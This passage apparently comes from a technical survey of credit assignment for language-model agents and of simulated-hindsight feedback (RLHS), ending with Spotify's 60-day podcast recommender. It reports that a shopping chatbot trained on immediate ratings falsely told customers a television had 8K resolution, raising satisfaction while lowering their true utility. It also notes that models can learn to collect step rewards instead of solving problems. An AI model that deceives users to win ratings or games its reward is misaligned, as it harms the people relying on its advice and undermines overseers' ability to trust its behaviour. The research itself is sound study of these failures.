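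Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *RREDCoT* that this is uniform redistribution. It is crude because it ignores what happened inside the rollout. An agent that finds the right web page in three turns and misreads it in the fourth gets −0.58 for each turn. These errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, but episodes with more decisions require more rollouts, as with the tutor's exam marks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* concludes that uniform credit works reasonably well for short reasoning but becomes less informative as agents take more turns. It also cites experiments in which agents trained this way fell into repetitive behaviour.

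### Reading credit from a reward model

When the score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, the same model can help to divide it. *RED* (2024) redistributes such a score over the tokens of a response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* traces the idea to RUDDER and says that RED estimates each token's contribution by linear regression on the reward model's internal representations. Applied to a reward model $R$, RUDDER's rule gives each token the change in the score when that token is added:

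$$r_t = R(x, y_{1:t}) - R(x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the response. If the running score is 1.5 and one rude word lowers it to 0.3, that word gets a reward of −1.2. The extra computation is small, since the reward model has to process the whole response anyway.

The survey reports that RED improved training compared with uniform credit, and *RED* states that its rewards lead to the same optimal policy as the original score. There is less reason to trust the intermediate scores, because a reward model normally learns from complete responses and nobody has checked its outputs on partial ones. The embedding LSTM of Early and colleagues had the same weakness, predicting totals well but individual rewards badly. *RED* also acknowledges that token-level credit can't accurately reward whole reasoning steps, which limits its use for mathematics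 and programming.

Unlike the other methods below, RED starts from human judgments. But people made those judgments before reinforcement learning began, and they judged single responses, typically around 500 tokens long in this kind of training. During training, the reward model scores each response immediately.

### Segments of a reasoning trace

RREDCoT applies RUDDER's optimal redistribution to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The state is all the text so far, so adding a given segment always leads to the same next state. The optimal reward for a segment is therefore the change it makes to the chance of a correct answer.

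RUDDER needed an LSTM to forecast that chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues use the language model itself, together with the correct answer $y^*$ and a written reference solution $u^*$. After each segment, they calculate how likely the model would be to give the correct answer if it stopped reasoning there, and how likely it would be to write the reference solution next. The reward for segment $t$ is proportional to the sum of the two changes:

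$$\sigma_t \propto \big[p(y^* \mid x, u_{1:t}) - p(y^* \mid x, u_{1:t-1})\big] + \big[p(u^* \mid x, u_{1:t}) - p(u^* \mid x, u_{1:t-1})\big]$$

Suppose the probability of the correct answer starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.15, 0.70 and 0.90 over three segments. If we leave out the second bracket, the changes are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.20, so the segments receive 6%, 69% and 25% of the credit.

These calculations only require the model to process existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. The alternative is to generate several continuations from the end of each segment and count how many reach the right answer. On one reasoning trace for each of 500 problems, sampling continuations took about 80 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor), while RREDCoT took about 0.3. The credits from the two methods correlated fairly well, especially towards the end of a trace.

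The second bracket is a proxy for the value of further reasoning, and it can mislead. If the model uses a valid method that differs from the reference solution, sound steps may lose credit because they make the reference solution less likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues accept that the estimates could even be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

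They also argue from RUDDER's first theorem that the best policy stays the same as long as the shares add up to 1. That theorem assumes a learner that adds up all later rewards, but RREDCoT multiplies the update for each segment by that segment's own share. For example, if the shares are 0, 0 and 1, they add up to 1, but the first two segments have no effect on training. Using each share alone is safe only when the redistribution is close to optimal. In the main experiment, the researchers also divided the shares by the sum of their absolute values, so the total falls below 1 whenever a segment has a negative share.

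For that experiment they trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with up to 25,000 tokens per response. Average accuracy over five test sets rose from 61.5% before training to 72.2% with GRPO and 74.5% with RREDCoT. RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO on four sets and lower on AIME 2025, with 58.3% against 60.0%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, each attempted eight times, so the deficit is four answers out of 240. RREDCoT's largest lead, on AIME 2024, is 14 answers out of 240.

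The redistribution may not account for the whole gain. RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO, so GRPO could have been trained for longer with the same computation. Each method also used its own learning rate, and RREDCoT's reward appears to have come from the probability of the correct answer, while GRPO's came from a program that marks answers right or wrong. A smaller test used the model's own answers instead of the reference solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and training responses of at most 1,024 tokens, RREDCoT beat published GRPO models on three of five test sets.

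### Turns of a web search

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply a similar idea to agents that look for the answer to a hard question by searching, opening documents and finding text in them. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the untrained model reads everything so far, and the method records how well it can predict the known answer. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token of that answer after $k$ calls. This number is never above zero, and the remaining gap is

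$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$$

The credit for the next call is the logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks the gap:

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose the gap is 4 at first, 2 after one search, still 2 after a second search and 0.25 after the agent opens a document. The credits are 0.69, 0 and 2.08. Their sum, 2.77, depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't collect extra credit by adding pointless searches.

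But the second search may have produced the link to the decisive document. TRACE therefore replaces each credit with a weighted average of that credit and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Near the end, it averages over the remaining calls. The second search now gets 0.92 instead of 0. The total credit no longer depends only on the start and end of the trajectory, which Tao and colleagues accept in order to credit delayed effects. They also add part of the final outcome to the credits for the last few turns, multiply the result by 0.2 and add it to the usual GRPO advantage, so the outcome remains the main signal.

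They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on invented questions that require at least two documents to answer. A program checked whether the final answer exactly matched the known one. The table shows percentage scores on BrowseComp-Plus, a test with a fixed document collection, and the average over that test and three others that use the open web. GiGPO refines GRPO by also comparing the actions different rollouts took from the same state.

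| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| 4B, average of four tests | 13.4 | 29.5 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| 30B, average of four tests | 16.7 | 32.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |

TRACE gained about five points over GRPO at both model sizes and scored higher on all four tests with each model. The larger model also learned faster with TRACE, passing GRPO's 200-step result on BrowseComp-Plus by step 160. The extra computation is one pass of the frozen model over the finished rollout, with no new text to generate.

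The episodes were probably shorter than the limits suggest. Training allowed up to 60 tool calls, and the published settings for the larger model cap a rollout at 48,000 tokens and 240 seconds. But 830 test rollouts that Tao and colleagues analysed averaged 4.5 tool calls each.

They also show where the credit falls in individual rollouts. In one, an agent had to find the former name of a software company. Its first search helped a little, the next four calls achieved almost nothing, and a reworded search then brought up the sentence containing the name. That search received 5.44 of about 6.6 in total credit. In a failed rollout, the agent had to count how many of three women had a certain surname. It searched a page for "Bush", found no match and answered zero, but the correct answer was two. The search received a credit of −4.05.

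In the second example, searching the page for the surname was a reasonable check, and the mistake was to treat an incomplete page as proof. TRACE assigns credit by how the returned text changed the frozen model's prediction of the answer, so it can penalize a sensible action that returns misleading evidence. It also requires a short answer known in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would transfer directly to a program spread across several files or a request with no single right response.

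### Hindsight without a separate classifier

Hindsight credit assignment normally needs a classifier to estimate how likely an action was given the outcome, which is hard to train when an action can be any sentence. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents HCAPO, which uses the language model as the classifier. HCAPO adds the outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to the action it took. This needs an extra pass of the model but no new rollouts.

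In theory, the credit depends on the ratio $h_t/\pi_t$ of an action's new probability to its original one. In practice, *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) divides $h_t$ by its average over the rollout instead, which can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose the outcome leaves the probability of a routine step at 0.9 and raises that of an unusual one from 0.1 to 0.5. The ratios $h_t/\pi_t$ are 1 and 5, so only the unusual step deserves credit. Dividing by the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7, gives 1.29 for the routine step and 0.71 for the unusual one.

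Chakrabarti and Indurthi restore the original probability in their own method, RELACE, by scoring each action with and without the outcome in the prompt. Even a correct ratio would reflect the model's assessment of its actions, whereas the classifier of Harutyunyan and colleagues learned from what actually preceded each outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* acknowledges that its method depends on the model's reasoning ability, so credit may be less precise with small models, and that prompts containing the outcome differ from those the model normally receives.

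Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra pass. They consider tasks that end in success or failure and in which an action always has the same effect. If $\Phi(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$, and the action leads to state $s'$, the hindsight ratio becomes

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

GraphHCA bases its credit on the logarithm of this ratio, $\log\Phi(s') - \log\Phi(s)$. In such tasks, hindsight credit is therefore based on a change in the forecast, as it is in RUDDER, which would assign the difference without logarithms, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

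To estimate $\Phi$, the method collects eight rollouts of the same task and merges identical states into a graph. Successful end states have a value of 1 and failed ones 0. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each followed. The factor of 0.95 makes long detours less valuable and guarantees a single solution even if the agents returned to earlier states.

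Suppose all eight rollouts pass through the same kitchen. Four open the fridge, and three of those succeed. The other four open a drawer, and one of those succeeds. If we ignore the factor of 0.95, the kitchen has a value of 0.5, the fridge 0.75 and the drawer 0.25. The logarithmic credits are 0.41 for the fridge and −0.69 for the drawer. GraphHCA then standardizes the credits of all actions taken in the kitchen to +1 and −1 and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

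The logarithm is harmless here, but it would distort the credit if an action's effect depended on chance. For example, one action might always lead to a 50% chance of success, while another leads to a 90% or 10% chance with equal probability. Both succeed half the time, but the average of $\log\Phi(s')$ is −0.69 for the first and −1.20 for the second, so the risky action would look much worse. This would matter for a tutor, because pupils respond unpredictably to the same lesson.

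Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The environment determines whether the agent has succeeded. Chakrabarti and Indurthi limited the agent to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop in their own tests. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. GraphGPO uses the same kind of graph but credits actions for shortening the distance to the goal.

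| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO | GraphGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 71.1 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 64.1 | 74.2 | 68.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| 7B, WebShop | 75.4 | 82.0 | 73.8 | 82.0 | 82.4 |

The improvement over uniform credit on ALFWorld is more than 23 points for both models. The choice among the finer methods matters less, and on WebShop GraphHCA does not beat GraphGPO by more than chance could explain. Zhu and colleagues found that averaging over what usually happens helps on ALFWorld. When they instead valued each state by its best continuation, the smaller model's success rate fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

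They also report that GraphHCA needs much less computation than HCAPO for credit assignment. Its calculations take 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.062% of the total time, against about 10 seconds for HCAPO. The overall saving is modest because an iteration lasts about 220 seconds, 184 of which the agents spend acting.

RELACE reached 96.35% on ALFWorld and 79.43% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, well above HCAPO. But RELACE also compares actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the ratio.

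### When finer credit misleads

Finer credit does not always help. GiGPO scores 18 to 20 points above GRPO in the household tasks but about three points below it in Tao and colleagues' web searches. HCAPO scores slightly below GRPO on WebShop with the larger model. Both deficits are small enough to be noise, but neither experiment shows a benefit. GiGPO depends on different rollouts reaching the same state, which happens often in a simulated household and presumably much less often on the web.

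*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies a way step-level credit can do harm. With few rollouts, an agent may try an unusual action only once and happen to succeed, and training rewards that action too strongly. Suppose seven of eight rollouts take the usual action from some state and four of them succeed, while the eighth tries something else and also succeeds. The estimated success rate is 57% for the usual action and 100% for the unusual one, but the second estimate comes from a single rollout. GraphHCA's standardization makes this worse, because it gives the unusual action an advantage of about +2.6 and the usual one about −0.4, and would do so even if the gap between the success rates were tiny.

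The paper's remedy is evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO), which pulls estimates based on few cases towards the average, a technique called shrinkage. For example, adding four imaginary cases with the overall success rate of 62.5% to each action would give estimates of 59% for the usual action and 70% for the unusual one, a much smaller gap. ECPO also gives less weight to the comparison at a state if outcomes among rollouts that took the same action vary widely compared with the differences between actions. The method still relies on repeated states, and where they are rare it falls back on uniform credit more often.

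Giving the step credits more weight can also hurt performance. When Tao and colleagues increased the weight of TRACE's turn rewards too far, the score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 35.6 to 31.1. Spreading credit over the longest window they tried reduced the score to 28.9, below plain GRPO's 30.0. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that turn rewards work best as a supplement to the outcome reward.

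A model may also learn to collect step rewards instead of solving the problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes PURE, a 2025 method that addresses this in mathematical reasoning. Suppose a grader gives each sound step 0.9 and each error 0.1. A solution with three sound steps and one error totals 2.8, while a correct two-step solution totals 1.8, so adding up the scores favours the wrong solution. PURE instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps, so at the start the wrong solution gets 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9.

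Unrecorded influences, such as the keenness of the tutor's pupils, can exaggerate an action's credit. The survey proves that they can also make it impossible to tell whether the action helped or hurt, however much data of the same kind there is. Suppose a tutor gives a diagnostic test to every anxious pupil and to no calm ones, never writes down who was anxious, and all her pupils pass. The anxious pupils might have failed without the test, which would mean it helped them, or the calm ones might have failed if they had taken it, which would mean it can do harm. Her records are identical in both cases. A transcript of an agent's session has the same gap whenever it omits part of the state of the website or computer the agent was using. If the environment is a simulator, researchers can fill the gap by restoring a saved copy and trying another action.

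### Automatic checks and late human verdicts

All these methods except RED divided an outcome that a program could verify. RREDCoT and TRACE also require the correct answer before training starts. The tutor has no such answer to give the model. After each lesson, she could measure the probability the model gives to the sentence "the pupil passed" and reward the changes in it. But that probability would be a forecast, and she would have to check it against real marks, because the model might simply assign higher probabilities after lessons that sound effective.

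GraphHCA also treats two rollouts as equivalent once they reach the same state, even if one reached it after a series of mistakes. This is correct when a program checks only whether the right object is on the right shelf, but not when a person's verdict depends on how the agent got there.

Fast outcomes are just as important to these experiments. GraphHCA's 150 rounds of training take about nine hours at 220 seconds each, but would take almost 25 years if every round had to wait sixty days for its outcomes. The methods that compare rollouts also need several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A simulator can reset the kitchen eight times, but a pupil who repeats a course remembers the earlier attempts. The tutor would have to compare different pupils, and their differences would add noise to every comparison.

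## Simulated hindsight: judging advice by its imagined consequences

A tutor who waits sixty days for every exam mark learns slowly, but if she asks pupils to rate each lesson as it ends, she learns how the lesson felt rather than what it achieved. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid both problems. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates what follows from a piece of advice, and an evaluator then judges the advice with the simulated outcome in view. The paper compares this with the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the evaluator judges the advice as soon as the conversation ends.

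### Buying a television

In one example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the product details.

| Option | Price | 8K resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | Yes |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended B and falsely claimed that it had 8K resolution. The customer bought it. A customer asked for a rating at that moment has good reason to be pleased, because B seems to be the right television and costs $428 less than C. If the television arrives without 8K resolution, the same conversation looks much worse. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight recommended C.

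Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

### Why immediate feedback rewards false hopes

An evaluator who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to predict its consequences, mostly from information the chatbot provided. Training can therefore raise the rating by improving the advice or by making the evaluator too optimistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

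To make the argument precise, let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the true state of the world, including whether B has 8K resolution. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility the customer can expect when the world is $s$ and the customer acts on $z$. Immediate feedback estimates

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the customer believes about the world. Simulated hindsight replaces this belief with the simulator's own estimate, $P^W$:

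$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

In both formulas, $z$ affects what the customer does. In the foresight formula, it also affects how well the customer expects that choice to turn out. Under the hindsight formula, the chatbot can still persuade the customer to buy B, but persuasion does not raise the evaluator's opinion of the television.

Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to the customer and any other television is worth $500. A customer who believes the false claim expects to gain $990 from B and $562 from C, so immediate feedback favours the false claim. If B lacks 8K resolution, the customer loses $510 by buying it, and hindsight feedback favours C.

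The simulator may lack information about whether B has the feature. If it assigns probability $p$ to B having it, the average gain from B is $1{,}500p - 510$ dollars, which exceeds the gain from C only when $p$ is above about 0.71. A simulator that usually treats unlisted features as present would therefore still reward the false claim.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to deceive, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. This requires keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, since otherwise the claim that misled the customer could mislead the simulator too. But even if the chatbot can't cause the simulator's errors, training can still favour advice that scores higher because of them.

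They also prove that seeing further ahead brings the evaluator's judgment closer to the truth. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the measured difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound covers only what happens after the evaluator stops watching. It assumes that the steps shown are correct, so it gives no protection against a simulator that is wrong about them.

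### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of advice: what to buy in an online shop, where to eat and which online course to take. In each conversation, the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features that might be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better, so even the condition labelled RLHF used no human feedback in training.

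Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate examples for testing. The researchers trained the chatbots with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without one. Most experiments used partial hindsight, in which the evaluator sees only some of the information about the outcome.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

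| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Because no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, which left them worse off than if they had left the shop. Liang and colleagues report the same pattern for restaurants and courses, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while simulated hindsight raised utility.

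The improvement is large, but 0.18 is still much closer to buying nothing than to a perfect choice. Satisfaction also fell, from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale, so a company choosing between the two chatbots by their ratings would pick the one that misled its customers.

Partial hindsight also leaves some bad advice unpunished. In another example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer wanted, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. A customer who later learns only that the purchase has the right racks won't discover the mistake. If the chatbot wrongly says that nothing in the shop is suitable, a customer who leaves empty-handed won't discover that mistake either.

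Training on shopping conversations also affected performance on other tasks. On hallucination tests from the TrustLLM benchmark, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% accuracy before training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with simulated hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise reports that RLHF makes language models more indifferent to the truth, in tests that include a marketplace dataset.

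### Two hundred shoppers

To test whether the results held for people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each one a shopping scenario with a required feature. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. The participants read prepared answers from the chatbot, decided what to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

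| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed between the two chatbots, so they would not have shown which one gave better advice. They also had no significant correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, although they did for the other chatbot.

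This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can help real ones, at least in a simple setting. But the participants were shopping for assigned requirements with imaginary money, and half of them finished in under five minutes. They gave their second rating moments after the first, once they had learned a real rather than simulated fact about the product. The study therefore tests the value of knowing the outcome, but not whether a model can predict an outcome weeks away.

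In a separate study, Liang and colleagues compared the simulated evaluator with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The evaluator preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because an evaluator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty.

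### A prediction in place of an outcome

In RLHS, the evaluator judges what a model predicts will happen instead of waiting to judge what did happen, so the method doesn't need a real outcome, unlike return redistribution. It also doesn't divide credit within a conversation, because the evaluator compares whole conversations. An abstract of an earlier version of *RLHS* attributes the benefit of hindsight to simply delaying human feedback, but the simulation makes that delay unnecessary.

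RUDDER's early rewards are also predictions, but real outcomes can later correct them. RLHS as tested has no such correction. If a simulator wrongly predicts that diagnostic tests help pupils, a tutor trained on those predictions will give more tests, and nothing in the training will expose the error.

Simulating thousands more courses would not solve this. It would measure the simulator's assumptions about diagnostic tests more precisely but add no evidence about the tests' real effect.

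The shopping task was easy to simulate because the outcome depended mainly on whether a product had a certain feature. Replacing Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator with the chatbot's own, less accurate model reduced true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. A course of lessons is harder to simulate because it has many stages, each of which changes the next. If a simulator predicted each day correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all sixty days right less than 5% of the time, though only some of the errors would affect the exam.

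Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture the causal relationships in a complex, multi-stage process. They propose simulations that adapt to the context and to what the user does over time.

### Simulated people and real people

Later work has tested simulated users more thoroughly than simulated consequences. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained otherwise identical assistants on conversations with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare them. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time when the simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and 58% of the time when the simulator had first been trained on real users' messages. A larger simulator produced a better assistant only if it had been trained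 on real messages, so access to human data seems to matter more than size alone.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and rated the service more favourably than people did. This bias would do little harm to RLHS if it raised every rating equally, because RLHS relies on comparisons. It would do more harm if it raised ratings most for the advice that annoys people most.

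Training on real conversations can also improve the ratings a simulator gives. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators to produce a user's private reactions and a score at every turn. As a training reward, these scores worked as well as those from a separate judge model and cut the computation by more than half. However, the scores still reflect immediate reactions to the assistant.

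The available tests provide less evidence of accuracy over longer periods. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated sixty days of everyday life, including delayed effects of people's actions, and produced more meaningful sequences of events and fewer near-repetitions than four alternatives. These results suggest that the simulated story is coherent, but it could still be a poor prediction of what a particular person will do.

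*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a closer check of a simulator that models how people respond to suggestions to exercise. The researchers compared the simulator's output with measurements from 28 participants over weeks 2 to 12 of a trial, then ran it for 36 weeks, beyond the period the trial covered. All 8,400 of these longer simulations finished with finite values, which rules out a numerical breakdown but doesn't show that the later weeks are realistic.

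In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in the UK to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with a chatbot for twenty minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. A simulator that predicted people would follow sensible advice and feel better as a result would have been right about their behaviour but wrong about the benefit.

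Users' early feelings can also be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that an AI system designed to build a relationship with its users made them feel better at first, but the benefit shrank over repeated conversations and did not lead to better psychosocial health.

None of these studies compares the simulated consequences of advice with what later happened to the person who received it. Evaluators can't replace those real outcomes by thinking harder about the future. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) asked raters which advice people would want now and which would help them more in the longer term, and it treats both answers as predictions.

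Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose following up with users who agree to take part, days or weeks later, to ask how things turned out. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate a chatbot and then, if the measures proved valid, to train it. Anderson and colleagues concede that such answers can be sparse and biased and can raise privacy concerns. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 95% of participants completed the follow-up, but that was an organised study, and ordinary users may be harder to reach. Follow-ups also bring back the delay that simulation avoids, unless early data from real users can predict the later answers. Spotify has used this approach for podcast recommendations.

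## Podcast recommendations at Spotify: learning from 60-day listening

A streaming service can see within seconds whether someone plays a recommended podcast, but it takes weeks to see whether they keep coming back. Spotify used to rank podcast recommendations by the chance of an immediate listen. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes a system that ranks them by how much listening they are likely to lead to over 60 days. The two rankings differ because the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. The new system now supplies recommendations to hundreds of millions of people.

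### The value of one recommendation

Maystre and colleagues look at how a recommendation affects listening to the recommended show. The most direct approach would be to recommend different shows at random and compare people's total listening over the next 60 days, but one recommendation is a tiny part of that listening. They liken this approach to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

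In this formulation, a time step is one day, and the state is everything the service knows about the listener. The action is the choice of just one of the app's many daily recommendations, such as the show on the home screen's banner. The reward is the number of different shows the listener plays that day. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the banner displays show $a$ today and the existing policy makes every other recommendation, today and afterward. If these values are correct, always choosing the show with the highest value gives a policy at least as good as the existing one.

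Let $p_1$ be the probability that the person plays the show today if the banner recommends it, and $p_0$ the probability if it doesn't. Let $V^+$ be the number of later days on which the person is likely to return to the show after playing it today, and $V^-$ the number if they don't play it today. Maystre and colleagues call this predicted number the show's stickiness. The value of the recommendation is then

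$$Q(s,a) - b(s) = (p_1 - p_0)\,\big[(1 + V^+) - V^-\big]$$

where $b(s)$ is the same for every show and so doesn't affect the choice. The theory discounts later days slightly, but the live system counts them equally and stops after 60. As in RUDDER, credit comes from a change in a prediction, so a recommendation earns nothing for listening that would have happened anyway.

The following numbers are invented.

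| Show | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | $V^+$ | $V^-$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new to the listener | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, new to the listener | 0.06 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C, already a habit | 0.70 | 0.65 | 30 | 29 | 0.10 |

A system that maximises immediate listens would choose C, or A if it could recommend only new shows. The formula chooses B, which fewer people try but more people keep listening to. It ranks C last because the person would probably play it without being reminded.

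The live system recommends only shows that are new to the listener and treats $p_0$ and $V^-$ as zero, so the score simplifies to $p_1(1 + V^+)$. To check this simplification, Maystre and colleagues selected recommendations for a group of people but never displayed them. These people were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected show as people who saw the recommendation.

Spotify already had a model for $p_1$. To estimate $V^+$, the researchers took everyone who had discovered a show anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier and counted the days on which each person returned to it. They used least squares to predict this count from a vector representing the person's tastes. The 60-day delay matters little for an established show, because thousands of people have already completed their 60 days.

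### What the formula assumes

The split into an immediate response and a later habit depends on several assumptions:

- The return is a sum over shows, and each show contributes the number of days on which the person plays it.
- Recommending one show doesn't change future listening to any other. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a new favourite may replace an old one and a poor recommendation may make someone close the app.
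- Once the person has played the show, it doesn't matter how they found it. Someone who clicks on a banner is as likely to return as a similar person who searched for the show. This is a version of the surrogacy assumption in statistics.
- The person's tastes, their history with the show and the immediate context, such as the time of day, contain everything relevant to the predictions.
- The existing policy has some chance of recommending every eligible show to every kind of listener, so the data allow a fair comparison between recommending a show and not recommending it.

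The second assumption lets the researchers ignore all other listening, which removes most of the noise. The third lets them pool discoveries from the whole app, which gives them far more data than the banner alone would.

They measured how much data this saves by comparing two of the policies from the live banner test described below. When they used each person's total podcast listening over 60 days, they could not distinguish the policies even with 2.56 million recommendations. A second estimate multiplied the rate of first listens by the average later listening of 7,000 people who had discovered shows earlier. The standard error using total listening was more than 350 times that of the second estimate. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, total listening would need more than 120,000 times as much data to detect the same difference. The second estimate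 is useful only if its assumptions are roughly right. For example, if a recommended show merely replaced another, the estimate would include the listening gained by the new show without subtracting the listening lost by the old one.

### Two live tests

The first test ran for one week in twelve markets. Editors picked 3 to 74 Spotify-exclusive shows for each market, and each participant saw one banner recommending a show they had never played. Maystre and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the old policy, the new one or one of two simpler variants, then recorded their listening for 60 days. For 37% of participants, all four policies would have chosen the same show, so the results cover the other 63%.

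The new policy increased the time people spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days they played it by 32% compared with the old policy, although fewer people tried the show. Median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few enthusiasts did not account for the whole gain. The predictions of later listening matched the results almost perfectly, even though they were based on data from people who had discovered the shows in many different ways. This supports the third assumption, at least for these hand-picked shows.

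The second test lasted nine weeks and changed the order of a whole row of recommendations, which could include any of tens of thousands of shows. It also measured listening throughout the app:

| Measure | Change compared with the old policy |
|---|---|
| Podcast listening time in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Listening to newly discovered podcasts in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| People with at least one lasting discovery in the first six weeks | +5.4% |

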